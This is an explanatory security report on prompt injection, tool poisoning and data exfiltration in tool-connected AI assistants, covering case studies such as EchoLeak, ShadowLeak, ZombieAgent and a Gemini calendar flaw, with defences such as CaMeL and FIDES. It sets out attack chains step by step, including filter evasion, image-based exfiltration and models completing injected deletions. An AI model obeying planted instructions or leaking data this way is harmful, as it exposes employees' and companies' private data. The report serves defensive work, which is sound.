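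A service account is easier to set up because one login covers everybody, but the application then has to check each employee's rights itself. If the assistant's service account can edit 2,000 calendars, a wrong calendar name in one argument could make it change a director's calendar. With the employee's own token, the same mistake would normally produce an error.

The application also has to recheck permissions after start-up. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent includes a third-party scheduling component and keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, uses account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

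Remote servers may not check who is calling them. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which about 41% had no authentication. Some of these may offer only public information, but if a server holds a key to a company system, anyone who finds the server's address may be able to use that key.

### A forged click in the browser

Software that connects a model to other services can fail even when the model makes no mistake. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it never checked whether a click came from the user. Another extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

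Claude received what looked like a legitimate request and carried it out using the employee's logged-in sessions. The fault was a missing check in ordinary code. Web developers have dealt with this kind of fault for years, and browsers do mark clicks that come from scripts. Training Claude to resist prompt injection would not have fixed it, because no hostile text had to mislead the model.

The attacker needed another extension in the same browser and could start only the nine existing tasks. These conditions limit the attack, but employees install extensions casually, and an extension with little access of its own could use Claude's. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the reading then happened silently. A company can reduce this risk by controlling which extensions staff may install alongside an assistant.

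### Who asks before something is deleted

The MCP specification says there should always be a person who can refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require the host or the server to ask for approval. The host can ask before forwarding a call. The server can also send a question for the host to display, which MCP calls *elicitation*.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found that servers and hosts often rely on each other to ask for confirmation. They describe a database server whose tool for deleting a database asks for confirmation, but goes ahead if the host can't display the question. Several popular hosts, including Cline and LibreChat, neither display such questions by default nor ask before forwarding a call. If connected to one of these hosts, the server would delete the database without confirmation.

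The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no built-in confirmation step. They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default. The researchers also paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 of those 41 that are finished applications, and 61% of the pairs had no enforced approval. The figure fell to 48% when they added seven closed-source products, which they assessed from documentation. The approval figures reflect default settings, and a company can often turn approval on.

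Some tools require the model to set a "confirm" argument before they act, but this doesn't replace asking a person to approve the action. In one test, the user asked an agent to delete an old note, and a tool result contained an injected instruction to delete another. The instruction didn't mention the confirmation argument, but models set it themselves and completed the extra deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. Across all versions of the test, four of five low-cost models carried out the injected deletion in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did.

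If every host asked before running any tool that its author hadn't labelled as safe, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 61% to about 5%. But users would be interrupted much more often. Among tools that an automated scan had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs that need the user's approval would rise from about 33% to 83%. The label also comes from the server's author, so it is not very reliable on an unknown server. For the company assistant, a short list of actions that always need approval, such as sending mail outside the company, seems more workable than asking about everything.

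### Misleading tool descriptions

A model chooses tools largely by their descriptions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that models pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so even an honest vendor can get a tool used more by overselling it. In *tool poisoning*, the description contains instructions that serve an attacker.

For example, a poisoned calculator tool might add two numbers, but its description includes an instruction to read a file of credentials and pass the contents as a third argument. The tool returns the right sum to the employee and also sends the credentials to the server's owner. The host has let a third party's text into the part of the context that defines what the assistant can do. The attack may work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the tool's description can also change how the model uses other tools.

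In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (March 2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues tried four such attacks on seven MCP clients in November 2025. The attacks aimed to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link and run a script from the internet. The researchers connected each client to a malicious server, made a harmless request and classified the outcome:

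| Client | Model | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | 4 | 0 | 0 |

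Huang and colleagues summarise this as an attack success rate of 0% for Claude Desktop and 100% for Cursor. Each client faced four attacks, so the 100% means that all four succeeded against Cursor. The 0% for Claude Desktop excludes a partial success, and four other clients would also score 0% if counted the same way.

The published results give one outcome for each pairing, so they don't show how often an attack would work if repeated. Some failures required help from the user. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only when the user explicitly told them to, and Cursor read the sensitive files after the user approved the tool, but it didn't warn the user about the risk. The approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long value, so stolen text could be out of view.

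The results can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The clients ran different models, and several of the blocked attacks failed because the model refused. Shaikh and Montaruli's study, published in November 2026, was better designed to separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. They tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, with 45 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests overall. Nine frameworks had almost the same rate, between 23% and 26%, while the rates for models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

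None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, though two did better by accident. One of these, Pydantic AI, rejects tools with duplicate names, and attacks on it succeeded in 16.6% of tests. These results are consistent with the finding that finished clients differ, because a client can add approval dialogs and file restrictions that a bare framework lacks. They also suggest that much of the resistance in the earlier test came from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

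The newer study also counts attacks that did quite different amounts of harm as successes. In 65% of the successful attacks, the strongest evidence was that the agent had made the call the attacker wanted. In another 23%, the agent had contacted the attacker's server. In the remaining 12%, or roughly 3% of all tests, a planted secret reached that server. Even 3% would be alarming for a tool that staff use every day, but a vendor or critic could cite either that figure or the overall success rate.

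Shaikh and Montaruli tested frameworks, not the seven clients, and no later test of the same seven appears to be available. The old results may no longer apply. Cline, for example, had an approval dialog in the 2025 test, but Yao and colleagues list it among the applications that don't ask for approval by default. A company should test the version and settings it uses.

Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious wording only partly helps. A scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless descriptions. A warning from the model isn't enough either, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a description as a prompt injection but still made the call the attacker wanted.

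### Tools that change after approval

An administrator who approves an MCP server is approving its tools as they are that day. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the server can change a tool's definition later, that the client has no built-in way to detect the change, and that the specification doesn't require a log of tool calls. Security researchers call such a change a *rug pull* when it is malicious. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes cases in which the attacker rewrites a description, redirects the connection to another server, or adds a backdoor through an update to one of the server's components.

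The application can save a fingerprint of each approved description and schema, and block the tool if either changes. This check misses a remote server that leaves both unchanged while secretly copying every message to somebody else. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on MCP, treats a mismatch between a tool's schema and its actual behaviour as a separate attack. A local server is easier to control because the company can keep the package and all its dependencies at fixed versions, but the company then has to review and install security updates itself.

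It isn't clear how often tools change in practice. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry entries for 89 days but didn't observe the live tools, and notes that earlier work hadn't measured how often live tools need rescanning. A monthly review interval is therefore a guess, but comparing fingerprints every time the client connects takes almost no computation.

An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name, and wait for someone to install it by mistake. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call this *squatting*. They also warn about tools and agents that load new packages while running, which can let an attacker in through an invented package name. They recommend that the company keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. As with packages, ordinary code has to enforce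 the list.

Estimates of how many servers are already poisoned are weak. The often-quoted figure of 5.5% comes from a study that catalogued 1,899 servers, but *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the rate is based on a random sample of only 83 of them, so it represents four or five servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned servers on the open internet in July and reports 47 tool-poisoning findings across 414 audited servers. A scan finding does not prove an attack, so neither number gives the odds that the next server a company installs is poisoned.

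### When model output reaches a shell, database or browser

An outsider's text may have influenced any argument in a tool request, so application code should treat those arguments as untrusted, like entries in a public web form. Some developers trust them more than form entries because the request came from their own assistant.

Suppose a tool converts attachments to PDF by running a command that includes the file's name. If the code pastes the name into a command line, a name with special shell characters can start a second command. The code should pass the name as a separate argument so that the shell never interprets it. This also prevents errors with ordinary file names that contain spaces.

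A supplier called O'Brien can cause the same kind of trouble in a database query, because the apostrophe may end the name early. Parameterised queries solve this because a database, unlike a model, can keep the argument separate from the command. The argument may still be the wrong name. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command to protect, so the code should run it under a read-only database account limited to the few tables the assistant needs.

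The chat window needs similar care because it often displays the answer as a web page. If the code inserts the model's output as raw HTML, a script copied from an email could run in the employee's session. Links are risky even without a script. In the phishing test by Huang and colleagues, Cursor displayed a "Click here" link that hid the attacker's address, which contained the user's account number. Continue also displayed the link, but showed the address when the user pointed at it. Images also need checking because a browser may fetch one automatically and send data out by doing so.

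The software that makes the connections has flaws of its own. Shaikh and Montaruli cite 14 registered vulnerabilities in MCP software, some of which let an attacker run code through the channel between a host and a local server.

### Why one minor tool can expose a whole agent

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker who controlled one low-risk tool could approve payments. The organisation had reviewed the agent's broad permissions only once, at deployment. The agencies don't specify how controlling the tool let the attacker approve payments. It could happen in two ways, which need different fixes.

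A tool might hold the agent's credentials if a developer runs every tool in one process, or gives them all the same service account because that is quicker to set up. An attacker who controls a currency converter can then use those credentials to approve a payment without involving the model. Giving each tool its own narrow credential prevents this, because a key stolen from the currency converter would only let the attacker look up exchange rates.

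A tool that holds no credentials can still cause harm through the text it returns. If that text leads the model to conclude that a supplier needs urgent payment, the model may request the payment tool, and the application will run it with the finance credential. Separate credentials don't prevent this confused deputy problem, because the payment tool is using the credential it should have. The finance system has to check the payment against records the model can't create or change, such as a purchase order that a person approved and the bank account already on file.

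A permissions review therefore has to consider combinations of tools. The converter was low-risk on its own but became dangerous, without being changed, once it shared an agent with a payment tool. Each time a team adds a tool that can send, pay or delete, it should recheck every tool whose results the same model reads.

Other agents made the problem worse because they had come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. If a payments agent treats "procurement has approved this" as sufficient, an attacker who compromises the procurement agent also gets past the payments agent. The payments agent should look up the approval in the finance system to see which person gave it.

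A useful audit log entry would record more than "the procurement agent approved invoice 512." It would also include the person whose request started the task, the credential the code used, and the tool results in the context when the model asked for the payment. These details wouldn't prove which text caused the request, but they could show an investigator, for example, that a currency converter had returned three paragraphs about an overdue invoice.

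## How do these weaknesses combine in a real data theft?

The agencies' procurement scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated a similar chain of small failures in a real product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email from an outside attacker could make Copilot send them private data without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

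### From an email to a leak

Only employees could use Copilot, but the attacker could email one of them. The attack then depended on that employee asking Copilot a question during normal work. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of what followed.

| Step | Component | Who wrote the text | Permission used | Check that failed |
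|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside email becomes searchable | Mailbox and injection filter | The attacker | Anyone's ability to send the employee mail | The filter treated the email as ordinary business mail |
| Copilot retrieves it beside private material | Copilot's search | The attacker, colleagues and the employee | The employee's right to read mail and files | Nothing kept outside mail apart from internal material |
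| The model follows the email | The model | The attacker | None; the private text was already in the context | The model didn't treat the email only as data |
| The answer includes an image address that contains private data | Filter on Copilot's answers | The model, following the attacker | Copilot's ability to display formatted answers | The filter missed some ways of writing an outside address |
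| The browser loads the image | Browser and a Teams service | The model, following the attacker | The browser's permission to load images from approved sites | An approved service forwarded the request to the attacker |

Microsoft's injection filter should have stopped the email before it reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioning AI.

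The attacker also didn't know what the employee would ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a common subject such as staff leave, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. They didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

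Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed the model to the most sensitive information there. Aim Security calls this an *LLM scope violation*, a form of the confused deputy problem in which an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to read. Copilot's access controls worked as intended, because the employee was allowed to open every file that Copilot retrieved. The email also included an instruction to the reader never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source.

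The researchers still had to get the data out. A web address can carry data, because the receiving server sees the whole address when a browser requests it. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter didn't recognise every way of writing one. A user would still have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which a browser fetches as soon as it displays the answer.

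Microsoft had another defence, a *content security policy*, which lists the sites from which the browser may load content. The list included Microsoft Teams addresses, and one Teams service would fetch any web address it received. The browser contacted the approved service, which passed the request, including the private data, to the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation.

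The main advance over an earlier attack was that the user no longer had to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### What researchers showed, and what attackers did

Aim Security showed that the whole chain worked. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, retrieved files and the names of the user and organisation. Nobody has reported an attacker using it. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had dealt with the issue before it affected customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the same, based on Microsoft's disclosure. The US cybersecurity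 agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, according to the CVE entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

In the statement, the spokesperson didn't explain how Microsoft checked. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves because Copilot's answer didn't name the email, and a company's network log might have shown only a browser contacting Microsoft Teams. The claim that EchoLeak had no victims is plausible, but it depends largely on Microsoft's word.

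The severity ratings also differ, with Microsoft scoring the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scoring it 7.5. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft gave a higher score because it also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small effect on *integrity* (whether data stays correct). Ravia's claim that the attack completely compromised data integrity goes further than either rating.

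The fix took about five months. According to The Decoder, Aim Security warned Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft released a first fix in April, and new problems appeared in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, dates the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. As far as Aim Security knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before the full fix.

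Reddy and Gujral also list the defences they expect to stop each step. They worked from public information and ran no experiments, so the list is informed guesswork, even though one passage refers to "our tests". They expect a strict content security policy to stop the image from carrying data out. Copilot already had a policy, but it failed because of one service on its approved list. A company that relies on such a list has to check what each approved service will do with a request, as well as who owns it.

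### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simpler way to judge this risk. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- an outbound channel, meaning any way of communicating externally that could carry the data to the attacker.

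EchoLeak needed all three weaknesses. If Copilot had excluded outside mail from its search, the attacker's email would never have reached the model. But users would have lost a considerable benefit, because Copilot couldn't have answered questions about a supplier's message.

If Copilot had read the outside email in a separate conversation, with no internal files, other mail or chat history, the model might still have followed the email's instructions, and the browser might still have loaded the image. But retrieval would not have put private material beside the email, so the image request would have carried little worth stealing. The separation would also have prevented Copilot from comparing the supplier's invoice with the company's contract.

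Without an outbound channel, the model could still have followed the instructions in the email and written the private data into its answer, but the answer would have stayed in the employee's chat window. The employee might have received a strange answer, but could already read everything in it. Removing the channel would have blocked the automatic image request, along with some useful links and pictures.

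Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of theft from AI products between April 2023 and February 2025. He writes that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. This fix is attractive because the assistant can keep reading both private files and outside mail, but it is hard to find every channel.

Companies that connect their own tools can't rely on a vendor to do this. Even a single connector can meet all three conditions. In Willison's example, an MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

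### A calendar event as the way out

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that an attacker could exploit without a web link or image. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini read the description, summarised the user's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. It then gave the user a harmless answer.

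SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attacker could read the new event. The Hacker News quotes Miggo's narrower claim that the event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". The same tool call could therefore leak data at one company but not another, depending on who could see the calendar.

Blocking outside images wouldn't have helped, because the data never left through the chat window. The security firm Praetorian, quoted in The Hacker News, warns that data may leave through any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to. This applies when somebody outside the intended audience can read the record, as when a support assistant adds a note to a ticket that the customer can open.

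### A rule about links that left a channel open

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT, preceded a similar attack called ZombieAgent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how ShadowLeak used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on an employee's computer could miss it.

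OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open links only exactly as it received them, which should have prevented it from adding stolen data to web addresses. *ZombieAgent*, a report by Radware, the security company that found the new attack, explains why this was not enough. The attacker could supply a set of fixed links, and ChatGPT's choice of which ones to open could still convey information. For example, a choice between two links can tell the owner of the linked site the answer to a yes-or-no question.

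Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on 16 December. Radware (2026) announced the attack on 8 January. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that ChatGPT's agent no longer opens links from emails unless the links appear in a public index. This would block new addresses that an attacker creates for one victim. However, the summary mentions only links from emails, and Radware had also delivered hostile text through shared files.

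Copilot had the same kind of problem again in 2026. The Next Web reports that the security firm Varonis found a chain of three bugs, called SearchLeak, that could leak mail, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to look for unusual connections to Bing's image service, which suggests that data again left through a trusted Microsoft address.

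| Flaw | How data left | Reported to vendor | Fixed | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An image fetched through Teams | January 2025 | First fix April 2025, full fix May 2025 | None |
| ShadowLeak | A web request from OpenAI's servers | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | None |
| ZombieAgent | A choice among fixed links | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | None |
| Gemini calendar flaw | A calendar event the attacker could read | Date not published in the accounts above | By the January 2026 disclosure | None |
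| SearchLeak | Automatic web requests, apparently through Bing | Date not published in the accounts above | By June 2026 | None |

These cases show what attackers could have done, but a company can't use them to estimate how often such thefts happen, because a thief who found a flaw would not report it as researchers do.

### The company assistant

The company assistant meets all three conditions in ordinary use. Stealing data through it would also be easier than it was through Copilot. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers needed an unusual link format, an image and a forwarding service. The company assistant has a mail tool. If the application code doesn't require approval, one call to that tool could send a contract to the attacker.

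| Part | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox search | Yes | Yes, from anyone who can email the employee | No |
| Drive search | Yes | Yes, if anyone saves an outside document there | No |
| Memory | Yes | Yes, if an earlier session stored hostile text | No |
| Sending mail | No | No | Yes |
| Creating calendar events | No | No | Yes, through guests or anyone else who can see the event |
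| Chat window | Earlier questions and answers | Anything the employee pastes in | Yes, if it displays outside links or images |

Removing the mail tool would therefore leave two other ways for data to get out. The team would also have to restrict who can see calendar events and stop the chat window from loading outside images. Links are also a risk, since an employee may click one.

The three conditions don't have to occur in the same conversation. If the team lets the assistant read outside mail only in sessions where it can't search the drive, a note saved to memory could still carry the attacker's instruction into a later session that has drive access. ZombieAgent exploited a similar gap. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory after using a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the service, so a planted memory could make it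 reopen the attacker's email in later chats.

### Harm that needs no outbound channel

The three conditions explain theft, but an attacker may want to destroy or falsify data instead. If the assistant can delete calendar events, a hostile email could make it cancel a director's meetings. No private data has to leave the company. The attacker needs only a way to get text into the assistant's context and a tool that can make the change.

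Radware's researchers altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. Miggo's attack on Gemini could also create deceptive calendar events. Closing every route for sending data to the attacker would not have prevented either harm.

A planted note with false bank details for a supplier can send money to the wrong account even if the assistant leaks no secrets and has no tools that can change anything.

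The three conditions don't cover ordinary mistakes either. No attacker was involved when an agent deleted Summer Yue's mail; it only needed permission to delete. An assistant that sends an invoice to the wrong person named Jo has private data and an outbound channel, but nobody has tried to mislead it. Showing the employee the full address before sending might prevent that leak, but excluding all outside text would not.

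## Which restrictions still hold once the model has been misled?

If a supplier's email has misled the model in a company assistant into requesting whatever an attacker wants, training and filters have already failed. Only the assistant's credentials, its tools and the ordinary code around the model can still limit the damage.

### Lowering privileges to match the text

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger who emails the employee can't search the shared drive or send mail in her name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either once it has read the stranger's email.

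For the invoice question, the application code would fetch the supplier's email and then refuse any request to search the drive, send mail or create events. The assistant could still tell the employee what the supplier said, but it couldn't look up the contract to check the amount. If the code fetched the contract first, the assistant could check the amount, but a confidential document would already be in the context when the hostile text arrived. The code would then have to block every outbound channel for the rest of the session, including links and images in the chat window.

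*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a severe test of this rule using ELBA, a system the researchers built to lower a model's privileges to those of any source it reads. They ran it on AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted the benchmark's standard attacks even without the rule, so the researchers changed the software so that a model reading an attacker's text received that text as its only instruction. Between 16% and 42% of the injections then succeeded without the rule, depending on the model, but none succeeded with it in 735 runs per model.

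This is stronger evidence than zero successful attacks in an ordinary injection test, because it didn't depend on the models resisting. But it covers only actions that the policy restricts. The rule also greatly reduced the share of users' tasks that the models completed under attack, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check for designers. It lists three properties an agent may have:

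- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session, unless a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it is broader because it includes changing state. It therefore also applies to an assistant that could cancel a director's meetings because of a hostile email.

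The company assistant and the email agent in Meta's example both have all three properties. A team could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't answer questions about a new supplier. Taking away its access to private data would defeat its purpose. The remaining option is to let it read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

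The "trusted recipients" part of that option offers less protection than it appears to. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a misled assistant could email a colleague in the employee's name and ask them to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. The attacker may then get what they want even though no data leaves the company. If outside text could have influenced a message, the employee should probably check it, even when it is going to a colleague.

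Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule applies to one session at a time, so a team also has to treat saved notes as untrusted input.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates deciding what to do from reading outside text. *SPILLWAY* (2026) summarises the design as a planning model that writes a program and an interpreter that checks the program's data flow. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program line by line.

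Suppose the employee writes, "Send the due date in the supplier's latest email to maria@company.example." The planning model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail. It writes something like this:

```
mail = latest_mail(from="supplier")
due  = extract(mail, "payment due date", type="date")
send_mail(to="maria@company.example", body=due)
```

The interpreter then does the following:

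1. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `mail`. The planning model never reads the contents.
2. It passes the email to a separate *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a date.
3. It labels each value with its origin. The date inherits the email's label, which records that an outsider wrote it. Maria's address came from the employee's request, so its label is "trusted".
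4. Before sending, it checks these labels against a policy. A sensible policy here would require a trusted recipient but allow outside text in the body, so the message goes out.

If the email contains an instruction for the assistant to forward a contract to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't open or send anything. The program has no line that opens the contract, and the attacker can't add one because the planning model finished writing the program before any software opened the email.

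The attacker can still change the date. If the email makes the quarantined model return 30 July instead of 30 June, Maria receives the wrong date and every check passes. If the employee had asked for a summary, the attacker could have written most of what Maria reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which hostile text in a calendar can't change who receives the day's schedule but can change what the message contains.

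### How the labels work

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the labels precisely for FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Each value has a list of people who may read it and a list of people who may have written it. When the system combines two values, *x* and *y*, the new lists are

$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

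$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are allowed to read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev are allowed to read an invoice. Only Ben and Chloe are allowed to read a summary of both, so the code blocks the summary from being sent to Dev. If an outsider might have written the invoice, the code also treats the summary as partly the outsider's work.

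A model mixes everything it reads, so the software can only assume that the output carries the labels of every input, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains. After a while every value carries every label, which the paper calls *label explosion*, and the labels no longer help to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Keeping outside text away from the planning model delays this. A designer can also add controlled exceptions, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as releasing specified sensitive data or treating selected outside text as trusted for a defined purpose. These make the system more usable, but somebody has to get each one right.

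FIDES also accounts for how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model gives an attacker one bit of influence, so a policy might let that answer determine whether an action goes ahead. Free text could contain new instructions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that both CaMeL and FIDES assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A poisoned tool description, or hostile text that the employee pastes into the request, can therefore corrupt the plan. These designs also don't stop a model from misunderstanding an honest request, or people from making mistakes in the labels and policies they write.

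The code in FIDES tracks data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not information that leaks through the agent's choice of actions, such as its choice of links in the ZombieAgent attack. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking all such leaks would forbid too much, since almost any visible action after reading a secret could reveal something about it.

### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents. CaMeL is an example of the most elaborate one, *code-then-execute*. All six are meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action after an agent has read it.

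| Pattern | What it permits | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions | Tool results returning to the model | Nothing through tool results, which the model never reads |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls, then reads the results | Adding or changing calls after reading | Change the contents of a planned call |
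| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Free text passing from these models to the main one | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads and a planning model acts, using names for hidden values | The planning model reading those values | Change a value or a draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program before reading | Outside text changing the program | Change a value or a draft |
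| Context-minimisation | The model turns the user's request into, say, a database query | The request staying in the context for the reply | Influence the reply through the retrieved data |

Map-reduce suits a job such as collecting this month's invoices from a folder. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

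A fixed plan gives less protection when its tools are broad. If the plan allows the assistant to find and move files, hostile text may still influence which files it finds and where it puts them. In one of the paper's cases, sensitive files end up on a public network drive even though the agent used only the commands in its plan. So the code must restrict the arguments passed to each tool as well as the choice of tool.

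The researchers think an email assistant's choice of actions is very unlikely to need to depend on untrusted data. That seems optimistic, because a lot of office work arrives as requests in other people's emails. An assistant told to "do what the supplier asks" can't make a detailed plan until something has read the supplier's request.

### Ordinary limits on tools

Much of the protection can come from controls that companies already use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each task short-lived credentials for a specific resource and action. For "summarise my unread mail", the assistant would receive read-only access to one employee's mailbox for a few minutes. A misled model could generate a request to send mail, but the mail server would reject it. Stopping the task doesn't necessarily cancel the credential, so the team needs a separate way to revoke it.

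The application should also check whether each call is part of the assigned task. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be allowed, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a new contract.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) counted how many of 33 versions of harmful tool calls each type of check would let through. A list of allowed tools let through 27. Simple checks on the arguments let through 18, because they missed tricks such as an extra recipient, and stricter ones let through six. A check that allowed only calls tied to the user's task and limited where confidential data could go let through one.

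The researchers then put this last check behind two small open Qwen2.5 models and ran 156 attacks on each. The models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the check let through two attacks on one model and 12 on the other. Both models are old and weak by current standards, but this matters less here than in a test of whether models resist attacks, because the check doesn't rely on the model refusing. In their simulations, the remaining attacks were low-severity misuses of allowed actions, such as a false statement in a permitted report or a phishing link in a permitted email.

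A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. It is safer than a list of forbidden commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* cites a fault reported in March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which checked only the first part of a combined command against its list. An agent can also get round such a list by writing a program, but neither method gives it access to files outside the sandbox.

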